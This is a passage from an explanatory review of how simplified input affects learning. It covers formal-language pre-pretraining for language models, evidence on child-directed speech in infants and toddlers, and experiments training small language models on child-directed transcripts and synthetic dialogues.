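A corpus can also affect later learning without containing any facts or English. It can instead use a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Dyck, for example, consists of properly nested brackets, such as ([{}]), while Shuffle Dyck requires every bracket to close but lets pairs cross, as in ([{])}. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to keep track of brackets that opened much earlier, just as it has to remember a distant subject to choose the right verb form in English.

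Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on such strings before ordinary text, a stage they call pre-pretraining. They measured the saving in training steps. Suppose that 500 steps on brackets followed by 6,000 steps on text reach the same loss as 10,000 steps on text alone. The saving is then:

1 − (500 + 6,000)/10,000 = 35%

The measured saving was 33% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens. Random strings made later learning worse, so the benefit came from the rules and not just from an early start. Too much training on brackets was also harmful. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and when the researchers removed parts of the network, they found that the heads most useful for brackets stayed important for English grammar.

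The saving is less reliable than that figure suggests, because the figure came from one training run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six languages, with three runs of each set-up from different random starting points. For the smallest models, seven of the eight English set-ups gained in all three runs. Across Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish, only 13 of 40 set-ups gained in all three runs, six lost in all three, and the other 21 had mixed results.

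Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used logical proofs instead of brackets and trained for much longer. They generated symbolic derivations from 247 rules of inference, such as deriving "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, discarded the parameters tied to the logical symbols, and then trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

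On 17 simple language tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension, this model reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random parameters. It finished training at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the model that started from random parameters and 80.3% for one that started with brackets. The gain in predicting text was much smaller, with perplexity falling from 11.18 to 11.07. On BLiMP, all the models levelled off at around 80%.

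The ten-point lead probably overstates the benefit. Cheng and colleagues included a task only if at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80% on it, which excludes any task where only the ordinary model did well. They also ran the full training only once for each kind of starting data, and the experiments on brackets show that a different random start can easily change the result.

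## What simplified speech does for children

Many adults also simplify their language when they talk to a child who is still learning to speak. This child-directed speech is slower, higher-pitched and more repetitive than speech between adults, and its sentences are shorter. Researchers call it infant-directed speech when the listener is a baby, and parentese when they mean mainly its melody and tempo.

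Developmental psychologists have credited simplified speech with holding infants' attention, helping them pick out words, building their vocabulary and teaching them grammar. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. It is also hard to tell which feature of the speech or interaction produces a given effect, because adults who raise their pitch for a baby usually also shorten their sentences, look at the baby and wait for a response.

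### What adults change

*Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development* (Ferjan Ramírez, Lytle and Kuhl, 2020) describes speech to infants as slower, with longer vowels and a pitch nearly an octave higher, or almost double the frequency. In *Acoustic regularities in infant-directed speech and song across cultures* (2022), 51,065 people from 187 countries listened to recordings and guessed better than chance whether the speaker or singer was addressing an infant.

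Speakers also exaggerate their vowels, so that "ee", "ah" and "oo" sound more different. A meta-analysis, *Acoustic Exaggeration of Vowels in Infant Directed Speech*, reports effect sizes between 0.41 and 0.69. The exaggeration may not be careful pronunciation for a learner's benefit. Kalashnikova, Carignan and Burnham (2017), in *The origins of babytalk*, tracked mothers' tongue and lip movements and found that neither produced the exaggerated vowels. Instead, the mothers raised the larynx, which shortens the vocal tract. The researchers suggest that speakers unconsciously try to seem smaller and less threatening.

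Parents speak to young children in very short sentences. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (Räsänen and Kocharov, 2024) covers 862,992 utterances by North American mothers and fathers to children of up to about seven. The utterances total 3.82 million words, or about 4.4 words each. In a 1977 study of 15 mothers, Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman measured about 4 words per utterance when the mothers spoke to their children and about 12 when they spoke to an adult. About 44% of the utterances to children were questions, compared with 9% of those to the adult. Speech to babies also includes many single words and isolated phrases, according to *Acoustical cues and grammatical units in speech to two preverbal infants* (2008), although the two mothers in that study also used some longer sentences.

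Adults talk to children mostly about things and actions the children can see. *Child-oriented word associations improve models of early word learning* describes speech to children as having many nouns and frequent repetition, with related words tending to occur close together. Adults often repeat a phrase while changing the words around it, as in "Where's the ball? There's the ball. Get the ball!"

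Räsänen and Kocharov found that as children grow, the utterances they hear become longer and more complex, the vocabulary becomes richer, and interjections become rarer. Several measures change direction at around 15 to 21 months, and multi-word utterances get slightly simpler at around 12 months before they start to grow. Parents may be adjusting to a child who has begun to talk and wants names for things, though the researchers warn that some of the pattern could come from combining many different collections of recordings. In Cox, Bergmann and Fowler's *A systematic review and Bayesian meta-analysis of the acoustic features* (2023), pitch and speaking rate also moved closer to those of adult conversation as infants got older, while the variability of pitch stayed exaggerated.

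Children cause some of the simplification themselves. Bohannon and Marquis (1977), in *Children's Control of Adult Speech*, observed 15 adults talking with a 32-month-old child, and the adults shortened their sentences after the child signalled incomprehension. So if how parents speak correlates with how well their children speak, either could be influencing the other.

### Holding infants' attention

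Babies cannot say which speech they prefer, so researchers measure how long the babies look at an unrelated picture while a recording plays. *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (ManyBabies Consortium, 2020) used this method with 2,329 infants aged 3 to 15 months in 67 laboratories. The infants heard up to eight clips of North American mothers talking to their babies and up to eight of mothers talking to an adult. They looked for an average of 8.21 seconds during the infant-directed clips and 7.38 seconds during the adult-directed ones.

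The consortium expressed the preference as an effect size:

d = average difference in looking time / standard deviation of that difference across infants

The average preference for infant-directed speech was 0.35 times as large as the typical variation between infants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.42. This average is reliable for a group but does little to predict any one baby's preference, since only 59% of the infants looked longer during infant-directed speech.

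An earlier meta-analysis had put the effect at 0.67. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found that this meta-analysis had misreported some effects and included some experimental conditions that it should have left out. The corrected and enlarged version, with 112 results from 30 papers, also gives 0.35. Because two quite different methods agree on its size, the preference is the best-supported finding about child-directed speech.

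The source of the preference is less clear. Infants may find the melody striking from birth, or they may come to like it because it accompanies smiles and play. In the multi-laboratory study, the preference grew by 0.05 standard deviations per month of age and was stronger in North American laboratories (0.44) than elsewhere (0.29). Both results suggest that experience matters. But Zettersten and colleagues found no effect of age in the published studies, and older infants may just be easier to measure.

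Evidence from outside Europe and North America is mixed. Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Variation in Infants’ Preference for Infant-directed Speech*, tested 200 infants at six African sites with the same North American recordings. The infants looked about 6% longer during infant-directed speech, a preference not significantly different from that of comparable infants in the earlier study. But Chatter Lab's *Do babies around the world prefer “baby talk”?* (2026) reports a preference in Chicago and none among Mayan infants in southern Mexico or infants on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. From ten months, the Chicago and Mayan infants preferred the speech of young children to adults' infant-directed speech. The Chatter Lab results are a reason not to call the preference universal, though they are preliminary and the researchers plan to collect more data with better recordings.

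*Testing the relationship between preferences for infant directed speech and vocabulary development*, a follow-up across several laboratories, found that the strength of an infant's preference for infant-directed speech did not predict vocabulary at 18 or 24 months. This is fairly weak evidence against a benefit, because a single short session gives a noisy measure of what an infant likes. But it does mean that claims about learning need more evidence than infants' attention to this kind of speech.

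### Finding and learning words

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant has to work out where each word begins and ends. One clue is how often one syllable follows another:

P(next syllable | syllable) = times the pair occurs / times the first syllable occurs

Suppose an infant hears "tur" 50 times, and "tle" follows it 45 times, a probability of 0.9. Almost any syllable could come after "tle", so even the most common one might follow only 5 times in 50, a probability of 0.1. The drop suggests that a word has ended.

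Thiessen, Hill and Saffran tested in 2005 whether infant-directed speech helps infants find word boundaries. Two groups of infants heard the same nonsense sentences, one group with the intonation of adult conversation and the other with infant-directed intonation. The syllable probabilities were the only clue to the word boundaries. Afterwards, only the infants who had heard the infant-directed version could tell the words from sequences that spanned a boundary. Since the sentences were the same, the benefit came from the intonation and not from simpler sentences.

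In 2013, Graf Estes and Hurley taught 17-month-olds the names of two new objects. The infants failed to learn the names from adult-directed speech but learned them from infant-directed speech. They failed again when every repetition of the infant-directed name had identical intonation. The infants seem to have needed variation between repetitions, since a high, slow voice was evidently not enough. Tsui and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which infants recognised words better a day later if they had first heard them in infant-directed speech.

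The researchers controlled the style of speech in these experiments, so the results are the best evidence that the melody helps infants learn. But the experiments were small, and the infants learned only a few invented words in a quiet laboratory. The history of the preference studies also suggests that early estimates of such effects may be too high.

### Speech to the child and speech overheard

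Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly asked whether children who hear more child-directed speech later know more words. Weisleder and Fernald (2013) made all-day recordings in 29 Spanish-speaking families in the United States when the children were about a year and a half old. In a day, one child heard more than 12,000 words of child-directed speech, and another heard only about 670. Children who were spoken to more had larger vocabularies at 24 months and recognised familiar words more efficiently. The amount of speech they overheard made no detectable difference.

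The style and setting of speech may matter as well as the amount. In *Look Who’s Talking NOW!*, the seven children who had heard the most one-to-one parentese in infancy produced an average of 1,653 words at 33 months, compared with 1,206 for the eight who had heard the least. These groups are the extremes of the sample, so the difference between more typical families would be smaller. *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?* describes the links between such features of parents' speech and children's progress as generally weak to moderate.

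None of this shows that the speech causes the progress. Parents who talk a lot may also pass on genes that help with language. They may have more education, more money or fewer demands on their time. Talkative babies also get more replies. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but adjusting for genes is much harder in an ordinary study of families. A randomised trial avoids these problems because chance alone decides which parents change the way they speak.

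### Coaching parents

Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues ran such a trial with English-speaking families in Seattle. They analysed 71 families, 48 with coaching and 23 without. Every family recorded two whole days at home when the child was 6, 10, 14 and 18 months old. After each of the first three recordings, coached parents had a session of about 45 minutes. The coach told them how much they had talked and how often they had used parentese and taken turns with their baby, then played them examples from their own recordings. The coach also suggested ways to talk during routines such as meals and nappy changes, and gave them a book.

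Parents in both groups came to use more parentese, but the increase was larger in the coached group (p = 0.038). The total number of adult words did not change significantly, so coaching changed how parents talked more than how much they talked. At 18 months, the children of coached parents produced recognisable words in more of the recorded half-minutes than the other children did, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations. The difference in parent-reported vocabulary was smaller, at 0.53 standard deviations, and only just significant (p = 0.046). The result from the recordings is more convincing because the people who coded them didn't know which families had received coaching, while the parents did.

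The trial is good evidence that coaching helped these children start talking, since random assignment makes shared genes an unlikely explanation. It is much weaker evidence that parentese itself helped. Coached parents also took more turns with their children, and those turns predicted the number of words at 18 months (r = 0.68) better than the increase in parentese did (r = 0.32). This comparison overstates the role of turn-taking, because the software counts a turn only when the child also makes a sound, so a child who vocalises more will produce more turns even if the parents do nothing differently.

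The analysis also left out 8 families, 7 of them from the coached group. The researchers had assigned 55 families to coaching and 24 to the control group. Two of the 7 had moved away and missed a session. Leaving out families who could not complete the programme weakens the protection randomisation gives, although so few families probably could not account for the whole effect.

Other programmes have targeted other parts of parents' speech. In *Talking about Words Boosts Preschool-Age Children's Vocabulary*, Rury, Kalil and colleagues (2025) sent nearly 600 low-income families three text prompts a week for six months, encouraging parents to talk with their preschoolers about words. This increased the children's vocabularies, though the parents were adding language rather than simplifying it. In *Impact of a Brief Group Intervention to Enhance Parenting*, parents of infants in a larger programme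 used more descriptive language 12 weeks after joining, but by 32 weeks the researchers observed no significant differences in how parents and children interacted.

### Does simple speech teach grammar?

Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman (1977) challenged the plausible idea that short, clear sentences are an ideal introduction to grammar in *Mother, I'd Rather Do It Myself*. They recorded 15 mothers and their children twice, six months apart, and asked whether the mother's style at the first visit predicted how much the child's grammar had developed by the second.

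A simple correlation would be misleading here, because mothers adjust to what their children can already do. Newport and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which remove the effect of a third variable:

r(xy, with z held constant) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose that mothers use longer sentences with more advanced children (a correlation of 0.6 between sentence length and starting level) and that beginners progress faster (a correlation of −0.5 between starting level and progress). Even if sentence length had no effect on progress, the correlation between them would be 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3, so shorter sentences would appear to help. The partial correlation, which controls for starting level, would correctly be zero.

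After this adjustment, most measures of how much a mother simplified her speech did not predict the child's progress. But children whose mothers asked more yes-or-no questions learned auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "will" faster. These questions put the auxiliary at the start of the sentence, where the child is most likely to notice it, as in "Can you see it?" Newport and colleagues concluded that a mother's style affects certain details of English but has little influence on the more basic parts of grammar.

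Furrow, Nelson and Benedict objected in 1979 that the children in the original study were of different ages, and reported that simpler speech did predict faster growth among children of the same age. Gleitman, Newport and Gleitman reanalyzed the original data in 1984, comparing two groups of children matched for age. They got the original results again, but most of the mother's influence was confined to the very young children, and in that group more complex speech went with faster growth. Because there were only 15 pairs to divide, neither the absence of an effect nor the surprising advantage for complex speech is strong evidence on its own.

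But later research points the same way. *Child-caregiver interaction in two remote Indigenous Australian communities* reviews several examples. Hoff-Ginsberg found that first-born children were ahead of later-born ones in vocabulary and grammar, and that their mothers spoke to them in longer, more complex sentences. Huttenlocher and colleagues found that four-year-olds used more sentences with several clauses if their parents did. They also found that preschoolers' understanding of complex sentences improved more over the year if their teacher used more of them. Heredity can't explain that result, because the teachers weren't related to the children, but teachers who use more complex sentences may also teach better in other ways.

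The melody of speech to infants might help them learn grammar even if short sentences do not. *Acoustical cues and grammatical units in speech to two preverbal infants* reports that mothers' intonation and timing marked clause boundaries within sentences as well as the ends of sentences. An infant could use these cues to divide a long sentence into parts. But the study measured only the mothers' speech, so it doesn't show that infants learned any grammar from it.

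### Children whom adults seldom address

In some communities, adults rarely talk to babies. Casillas, Brown and Levinson recorded young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where people spoke directly to a child for about 3.6 minutes per hour. The children still began to babble, say words and combine them at about the same ages as children in Western countries. The researchers later found much the same on Rossel Island.

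Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) found in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* that Tseltal infants understood common nouns, as well as greetings they could have learned only by overhearing other people. This is evidence against the idea that children learn only from speech addressed to them. Overheard speech may have predicted nothing in Weisleder and Fernald's families because those children had less practice learning from it, or because the useful part was mixed with a lot of speech that was not useful.

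Milestones are a coarse measure, though, because two children can say their first word at the same age and have very different vocabularies a year later. In 2012, Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow studied another Mayan village, where most of the speech that children heard was not addressed to them. They found that the variety of words adults addressed to children at 24 months still predicted the children's vocabulary at 35 months, while overheard speech did not. Most likely, children need very little simplified speech to get started with language, while the amount of speech addressed to them affects how many words they know. That would explain both sets of findings, but it rests on small samples from a few villages.

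### Is simplicity the active ingredient?

Researchers have studied child-directed speech for decades but have seldom tested whether children learn better from it than from ordinary speech. Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler (2024), in *Does child-directed speech facilitate language development in all domains?*, coded 942 studies by the speech features they examined, the learning they measured and whether they compared the two styles. *Is child-directed speech tailored to aid language development?* reviews this literature and finds evidence of a benefit only in some very specific areas of language and learning tasks. Child-directed speech is widespread in some cultures, and children who hear more language tend to learn more of it, but the paper argues that these facts do not show that adults speak this way in order to teach, or that the style itself helps.

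The studies that do separate the features give little evidence that simplicity helps. The experiments on finding and learning words kept the words the same and changed the intonation, and children succeeded when it was varied but not when it was uniform. For older children, richer language seems to be better. *Longitudinal links between maternal directives, children’s engagement in family conversations* found that three-year-olds whose mothers used a more diverse vocabulary and gave fewer orders about how to behave had better spoken language at four, even after controlling for the children's skills at three.

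Nearly all the mothers in these studies simplified their speech a great deal. If a typical mother uses four words per utterance, a study might compare mothers who use three and a half with mothers who use five, but it can't show what would happen to a toddler who heard only twelve-word sentences. Children might still need some simplification, even if they gain nothing from more. The evidence from Tseltal and Rossel children comes closest to testing this, and it suggests that simplification isn't essential for reaching the early milestones. These children do hear some speech meant for them, however, and nobody has measured whether those few minutes help them more than the hours of talk around them.

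"Simple" may also be the wrong word for good speech to a child. *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?* lists both repetition and a diverse vocabulary among the features that predict progress, along with sentences whose length suits the child's level. Parents can provide both repetition and variety by repeating words that are new to the child while continuing to add others. The right sentence length depends on the child's age, which fits the way parents' speech changes over the first years.

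The evidence is strongest for an exaggerated and varied melody. It holds the attention of most groups of infants that researchers have tested, and in small experiments it helped infants pick out words and learn their meanings. Speaking to children directly probably helps them build a vocabulary, and in one small trial, coaching parents to do this in a lively, responsive way helped their children say more words. For grammar, the best evidence is for using particular constructions, such as questions that begin with an auxiliary verb, and more complex sentences as the child grows. No study described here shows that shorter sentences or easier words, with everything else held constant, make children learn language faster.

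## Language models trained on speech to children

Researchers can train one language model on simplified speech and another on encyclopaedia articles, a comparison nobody could make by raising children. Most take the speech from CHILDES (the Child Language Data Exchange System), an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the people around them. These transcripts are repetitive but were produced by people, so they can also help researchers separate the effect of repetition from the effect of imitating a generator model.

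### The BabyBERTa result

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, reported that a small model could learn nearly as much grammar from speech to children as a large model had learned from thousands of times as much ordinary text. They trained BabyBERTa, a model with about 8 million parameters, on 5 million words of American English speech to children aged one to six. It is a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token. They compared it with RoBERTa-base, a masked model with 125 million parameters that another group had trained on 30 billion words.

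The researchers also wrote Zorro, a grammar test with 23 types of minimal pair. They used only words from BabyBERTa's small vocabulary and balanced how often those words occur in the corpora they wanted to compare. BabyBERTa passed 80.5% of the pairs and RoBERTa-base passed 81.0%. According to Hugging Face's *BabyBERTa 2*, the scores on a later version of the test were 80.3% and 82.6%.

Much of BabyBERTa's success came from the training method. When Huebner and colleagues trained the standard RoBERTa design on the same 5 million words, it scored only 59.2%. Standard masked training leaves about a tenth of the target tokens visible, so the model can get those right by copying them. Hiding every target token raised BabyBERTa's score from 56.4% to 80.5%.

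Even that improvement depended on how the researchers scored the test. In the main comparison, they gave each model the complete sentence and added up its prediction errors. A model that has learned to copy visible words will predict both sentences of a pair well, whether or not they are grammatical. The alternative is to hide one word at a time:

score = Σ log P(word | all the other words in the sentence)

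The table gives the percentage of pairs passed under each method.

| Model and training text | Whole sentence visible | One word hidden at a time |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa, speech to children | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| BabyBERTa with standard masking, speech to children | 60.5 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa, speech to children | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa, 30 billion words | 82.5 | 90.2 |

The BabyBERTa scores here are averages of ten runs, whereas the 80.5% came from the best of three. When one word is hidden at a time, the model trained on 30 billion words leads by 12 points instead of nearly tying, and the change in masking makes almost no difference. Huebner and colleagues prefer to leave the whole sentence visible because people judge sentences that way. But if the same model scores 82% or 90% depending on the format, the lower score probably understates its grammatical ability. The more modest result is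 that ten passes over 5 million words were enough for a small model to get 78% of the pairs right, though it was still at chance on several types, including gender agreement and ellipsis.

Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on three corpora of about the same size: speech to children, Wikipedia, and Newsela, which contains news articles that professional writers had simplified for children. The model scored 79.0% with Newsela, 77.2% with speech to children and 73.0% with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia models did worst on test pairs involving questions. At least 40% of the sentences in the speech to children are questions, compared with at most 1% in Wikipedia, so part of the advantage of speech to children over Wikipedia depends on how many questions the test contains. The model scored 83.8% when trained on a mixture of all three corpora and 78.9% when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia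 alone.

### Five corpora of the same size

Feng and colleagues made a broader comparison, using five corpora of about 29 million words each: the English part of CHILDES (including the children's own speech), the team's synthetic TinyDialogues, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and a sample of the mixed BabyLM corpus. They trained GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa from scratch on each corpus. Both models had about 125 million parameters.

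Each GPT-4 prompt for TinyDialogues specified the child's age, the type of conversation, its approximate length and the other participants. It also required the dialogue to include a noun, a verb and an adjective that a child of that age would know. In one dialogue for age two, a babysitter explains to a toddler why the swimming pool is empty.

Feng and colleagues tested grammar with Zorro. They also tested whether the models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar two such lists, a and b, are:

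cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The word-similarity score is the rank correlation between these cosines and people's ratings of the same word pairs. A score of 1 would mean that both rank the pairs in the same order.

| Corpus | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
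| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

GPT-2 did about as well on grammar when trained on real speech to children as when trained on Wikipedia, but 4.6 points worse than when trained on the mixture. Speech to children was also the worst corpus for word similarity with both models. These results don't suggest that children learn efficiently because the language they hear is unusually good training data. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that children have a better way of learning.

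RoBERTa scored 20 points higher on grammar when trained on synthetic dialogue than on real dialogue, but GPT-2 scored only 0.2 points higher. There are several reasons to be cautious about the RoBERTa result. RoBERTa scored between 58% and 63% with each of the other four corpora, although they have little in common. Huebner and colleagues' standard RoBERTa also scored 59.2% when trained on speech to children, so this design seems to do badly on small corpora in general. Feng and colleagues also presented each synthetic conversation as one complete example, but cut the other corpora into blocks of 512 tokens that could start or end anywhere. Finally, the RoBERTa scores are averages of only two runs. The advantage of synthetic dialogue on word similarity is more convincing, because it appears with both models and the GPT-2 scores hardly varied between runs.

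Feng and colleagues did not establish why the real speech did worse, as *Baby Scale* (2026) also points out. About 90% of the CHILDES text comes from conversations with children aged two to five, and its utterances average 3.9 words, compared with 13.4 in TinyDialogues. A limited vocabulary is not a sufficient explanation, because GPT-2 learned grammar equally well from CHILDES, which has about 74,500 different words, and the Wikipedia sample, which has 644,000. Mixing different kinds of text may help more than adding rare words, since mixtures did best with both GPT-2 and BabyBERTa.

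### How word frequency can look like grammar

A model can pass or fail a minimal pair because of how often its words appeared in the training data. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compares English corpora of speech to children and Wikipedia text. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the speech to children and 5 times in Wikipedia, while "author" occurs twice in the speech to children and 673 times in Wikipedia. A model that has hardly ever seen "author" has had little chance to learn that it is a singular noun, even if it handles other singular nouns well.

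Suppose two models have learned subject-verb agreement equally well. Each chooses the right sentence 90% of the time when the noun is familiar and guesses when it is not. If 80% of the nouns in a test are familiar to the model trained on child speech and only 30% to the model trained on Wikipedia, their scores are:

child speech: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Wikipedia: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%

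The 20-point gap has nothing to do with grammar, and a test full of words like "author" would reverse it.

Padovani and colleagues trained eight-layer masked models and next-token models on either adults' speech to children or Wikipedia, in English, French and German. The two corpora in each language were the same size, between 2.3 and 4.3 million words depending on the language. The researchers then evaluated the models on existing grammar tests.

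The results depended on the test. On BLiMP, models trained on speech to children tied with those trained on Wikipedia. On Zorro, the next-token model did better with speech to children (76% against 69%), partly because of the questions. On CLAMS, which tests only subject-verb agreement, both kinds of model did better with Wikipedia in all three languages. For next-token models, the difference was 11 points in English, 16 in French and 12 in German. However, CLAMS does not balance word frequencies, and some of its words never appear in the training text.

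The researchers therefore built a version that does, called FIT-CLAMS. They kept only nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora, sorted them into ten frequency bands, and chose words from every band. They did this twice, once using the frequencies in child speech and once using those in Wikipedia, which gave two sets of pairs for each language. Within a pair, the verb stays the same and the noun changes, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The score uses only the verb:

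difference = log P(verb | correct noun) − log P(verb | wrong noun)

A positive difference counts as a pass. A verb that is common in one corpus gets a higher probability in both sentences, so its frequency alone cannot determine the result. The table shows the percentage of pairs that next-token models passed.

| Training text | Words chosen from | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
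| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

The choice of words made an 11-point difference for the French model trained on speech to children, so word frequency matters. But the models trained on Wikipedia scored 8 to 10 points higher even on words chosen to suit speech to children. This is the best evidence against a general grammatical benefit from such speech, although it covers only one rule. The test sentences are also closer to written prose than to speech to children. Utterances in these corpora average about six words, and a sentence like "the farmer next to the guards arrives" is probably very rare.

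Other studies that Padovani and colleagues review disagree about more complicated rules. To turn "The boy who is asleep can swim" into a question, a speaker must move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Yedetore and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on speech to children relied on word order and did not learn this rule. In the same year, Mueller and Linzen found that pretraining on simpler text made models more likely to generalise according to sentence structure, and required much less text than pretraining on sources such as Wikipedia.

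The agreement results also count against the idea that repetitive text is generally easier to learn from. Only 27.5% of three-word sequences in the English child speech were distinct, compared with 68.2% in Wikipedia, yet models learned agreement better from Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues suggest that repetitive text lets a model rely on memorising, while varied text makes it find general patterns. Word frequency did explain less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, but this evidence is weak because the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Repetition could still help a model write coherently, which the LlamaTales experiment examined but none of these studies measured.

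Transcripts also leave out the melody of speech, which is the feature of child-directed speech with the best evidence in infants. In 2020, Gelderloos and colleagues trained models on recorded speech. Child-directed recordings seemed to help early in training, but models trained on speech between adults generalised better in the end.

### Learning what verbs mean

Speech to children might be more useful for learning words than for learning grammar. You et al. (2021) argued that its statistics make it well suited to learning verb meanings without any knowledge of syntax, but they tested only 32 verbs. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet et al. (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens of speech to children, conversation between adults, general written English or Wikipedia, and tested between 801 and 2,765 verbs per corpus.

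The test used pairs of sentences from each corpus. One sentence in each pair came from a part of the corpus that the model had not seen, and the other was the same sentence with its main verb replaced by another of similar frequency. One pair is "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". The model trained on speech to children preferred the original sentence in 92.9% of its pairs.

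The researchers then altered the training text in two ways. One version shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys the syntax but keeps the same words together. The other kept the word order but replaced the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around the verb. Shuffling did more harm in all four corpora, and Padovani and colleagues conclude that verb learning depends more on syntax than on neighbouring words. The comparison is uneven, though, because the replacement changed only about 10% of the words in the speech to children and 26% in Wikipedia, while shuffling can move any word in a sentence.

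Shuffling lowered accuracy by 13.0 points for speech to children, 14.2 for Wikipedia and 16.2 for general written English. The drop for conversation between adults was 12.5 points, not significantly different from the drop for speech to children. So conversation in general has the small advantage, and simplifying it for a child adds nothing measurable.

With every corpus, the models learned to choose the right verb before they learned agreement. The gap was widest with speech to children. After one pass through that corpus, the model passed almost 80% of the verb pairs but fewer than 60% of the agreement pairs. A wide gap can come from slow progress in grammar as well as fast progress in meaning, so it is not necessarily an advantage.

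The verb test is also limited because it uses only sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, which are unusual in a corpus whose sentences average 4.6 words. And because models did well only on pairs from their own corpus, the test may partly measure how familiar a model is with one style of speech. Still, *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes an experiment on German that also suggests grammar and vocabulary benefit from different text. Models learned syntax better from complex constructions and words better from fragments.

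### Real and synthetic dialogue

Models trained on TinyDialogues score high, which might suggest that synthetic dialogues can replace scarce transcripts. To check how closely the two resemble each other, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared synthetic dialogues for each of the four ages with real conversations with toddlers up to three, with older children, in classrooms, and between adults.

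In the table, fragments are utterances without a predicate, such as "All gone!", and complex utterances have at least two predicates. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between each turn and the other speaker's reply, computed from vectors produced by an existing model.

| Conversations | Fragments | Complex utterances | Similarity of neighbouring turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, toddlers | 46.0% | 8.9% | 0.30 |
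| Real, older children | 39.3% | 14.4% | 0.26 |
| Real, classrooms | 31.3% | 27.0% | 0.27 |
| Real, adults | 38.1% | 24.6% | 0.22 |
| Synthetic, age 2 | 30.0% | 51.3% | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, age 5 | 5.0% | 66.2% | 0.46 |
| Synthetic, age 10 | 2.1% | 75.2% | 0.41 |
| Synthetic, age 15 | 1.2% | 83.1% | 0.38 |

Real speakers of every age leave many utterances incomplete. GPT-4's synthetic conversations include some incomplete utterances for two-year-olds but almost none for older children. Even at age two, more than half of the synthetic utterances are complex, twice the rate in real conversation between adults. Real speakers also drift much further from what the other person has just said, and they interrupt and correct themselves.

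Differences in how the two sources divide speech probably exaggerate the gap. CHILDES often lists consecutive utterances by the same speaker separately, while a synthetic turn can contain several sentences. In the swimming-pool dialogue, the babysitter says, "We let the water out. It went down, down, down." These two simple sentences could count as one complex utterance because together they have two predicates. Longer turns are also more likely to share a topic with neighbouring turns. Splitting the synthetic turns into sentences would show how much of the difference remains, but it would probably not bring the fragment rate for older children anywhere near 40%.

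The two sources match better on vocabulary. In both, words become less concrete as the children get older, and at the older ages both use about the same variety of words. A researcher who checked only the vocabulary could easily conclude that the synthetic dialogues were realistic.

Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that TinyDialogues may produce good grammar scores because it lacks fragments. Minimal pairs consist of complete sentences, so training on complete sentences prepares a model for them. On this account, Feng and colleagues' result shows that training on tidy written English helps a model on tests that use the same kind of English, but it provides little evidence about what a child could learn from real talk. Bunzeck and Padovani also cite a 2026 study in which models trained on CHILDES learned to predict expressions that refer back to something in the conversation, while models trained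 on TinyDialogues did not.

Fine-tuning on real transcripts may make generated dialogues more realistic. In a pilot experiment, Bunzeck and Padovani fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts paired with real CHILDES transcripts, using about 5% of the data they had prepared. The model then generated 250 dialogues from 25 new prompts. Fragments made up 39.4% of the utterances and complex utterances 8.6%, both within or close to the range for real children. The researchers have not yet shown that these dialogues make sense or suit the child's stated age. They had to raise the sampling temperature to 1.2 because at 0.8 some dialogues consisted of a single repeated word.

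### Starting small

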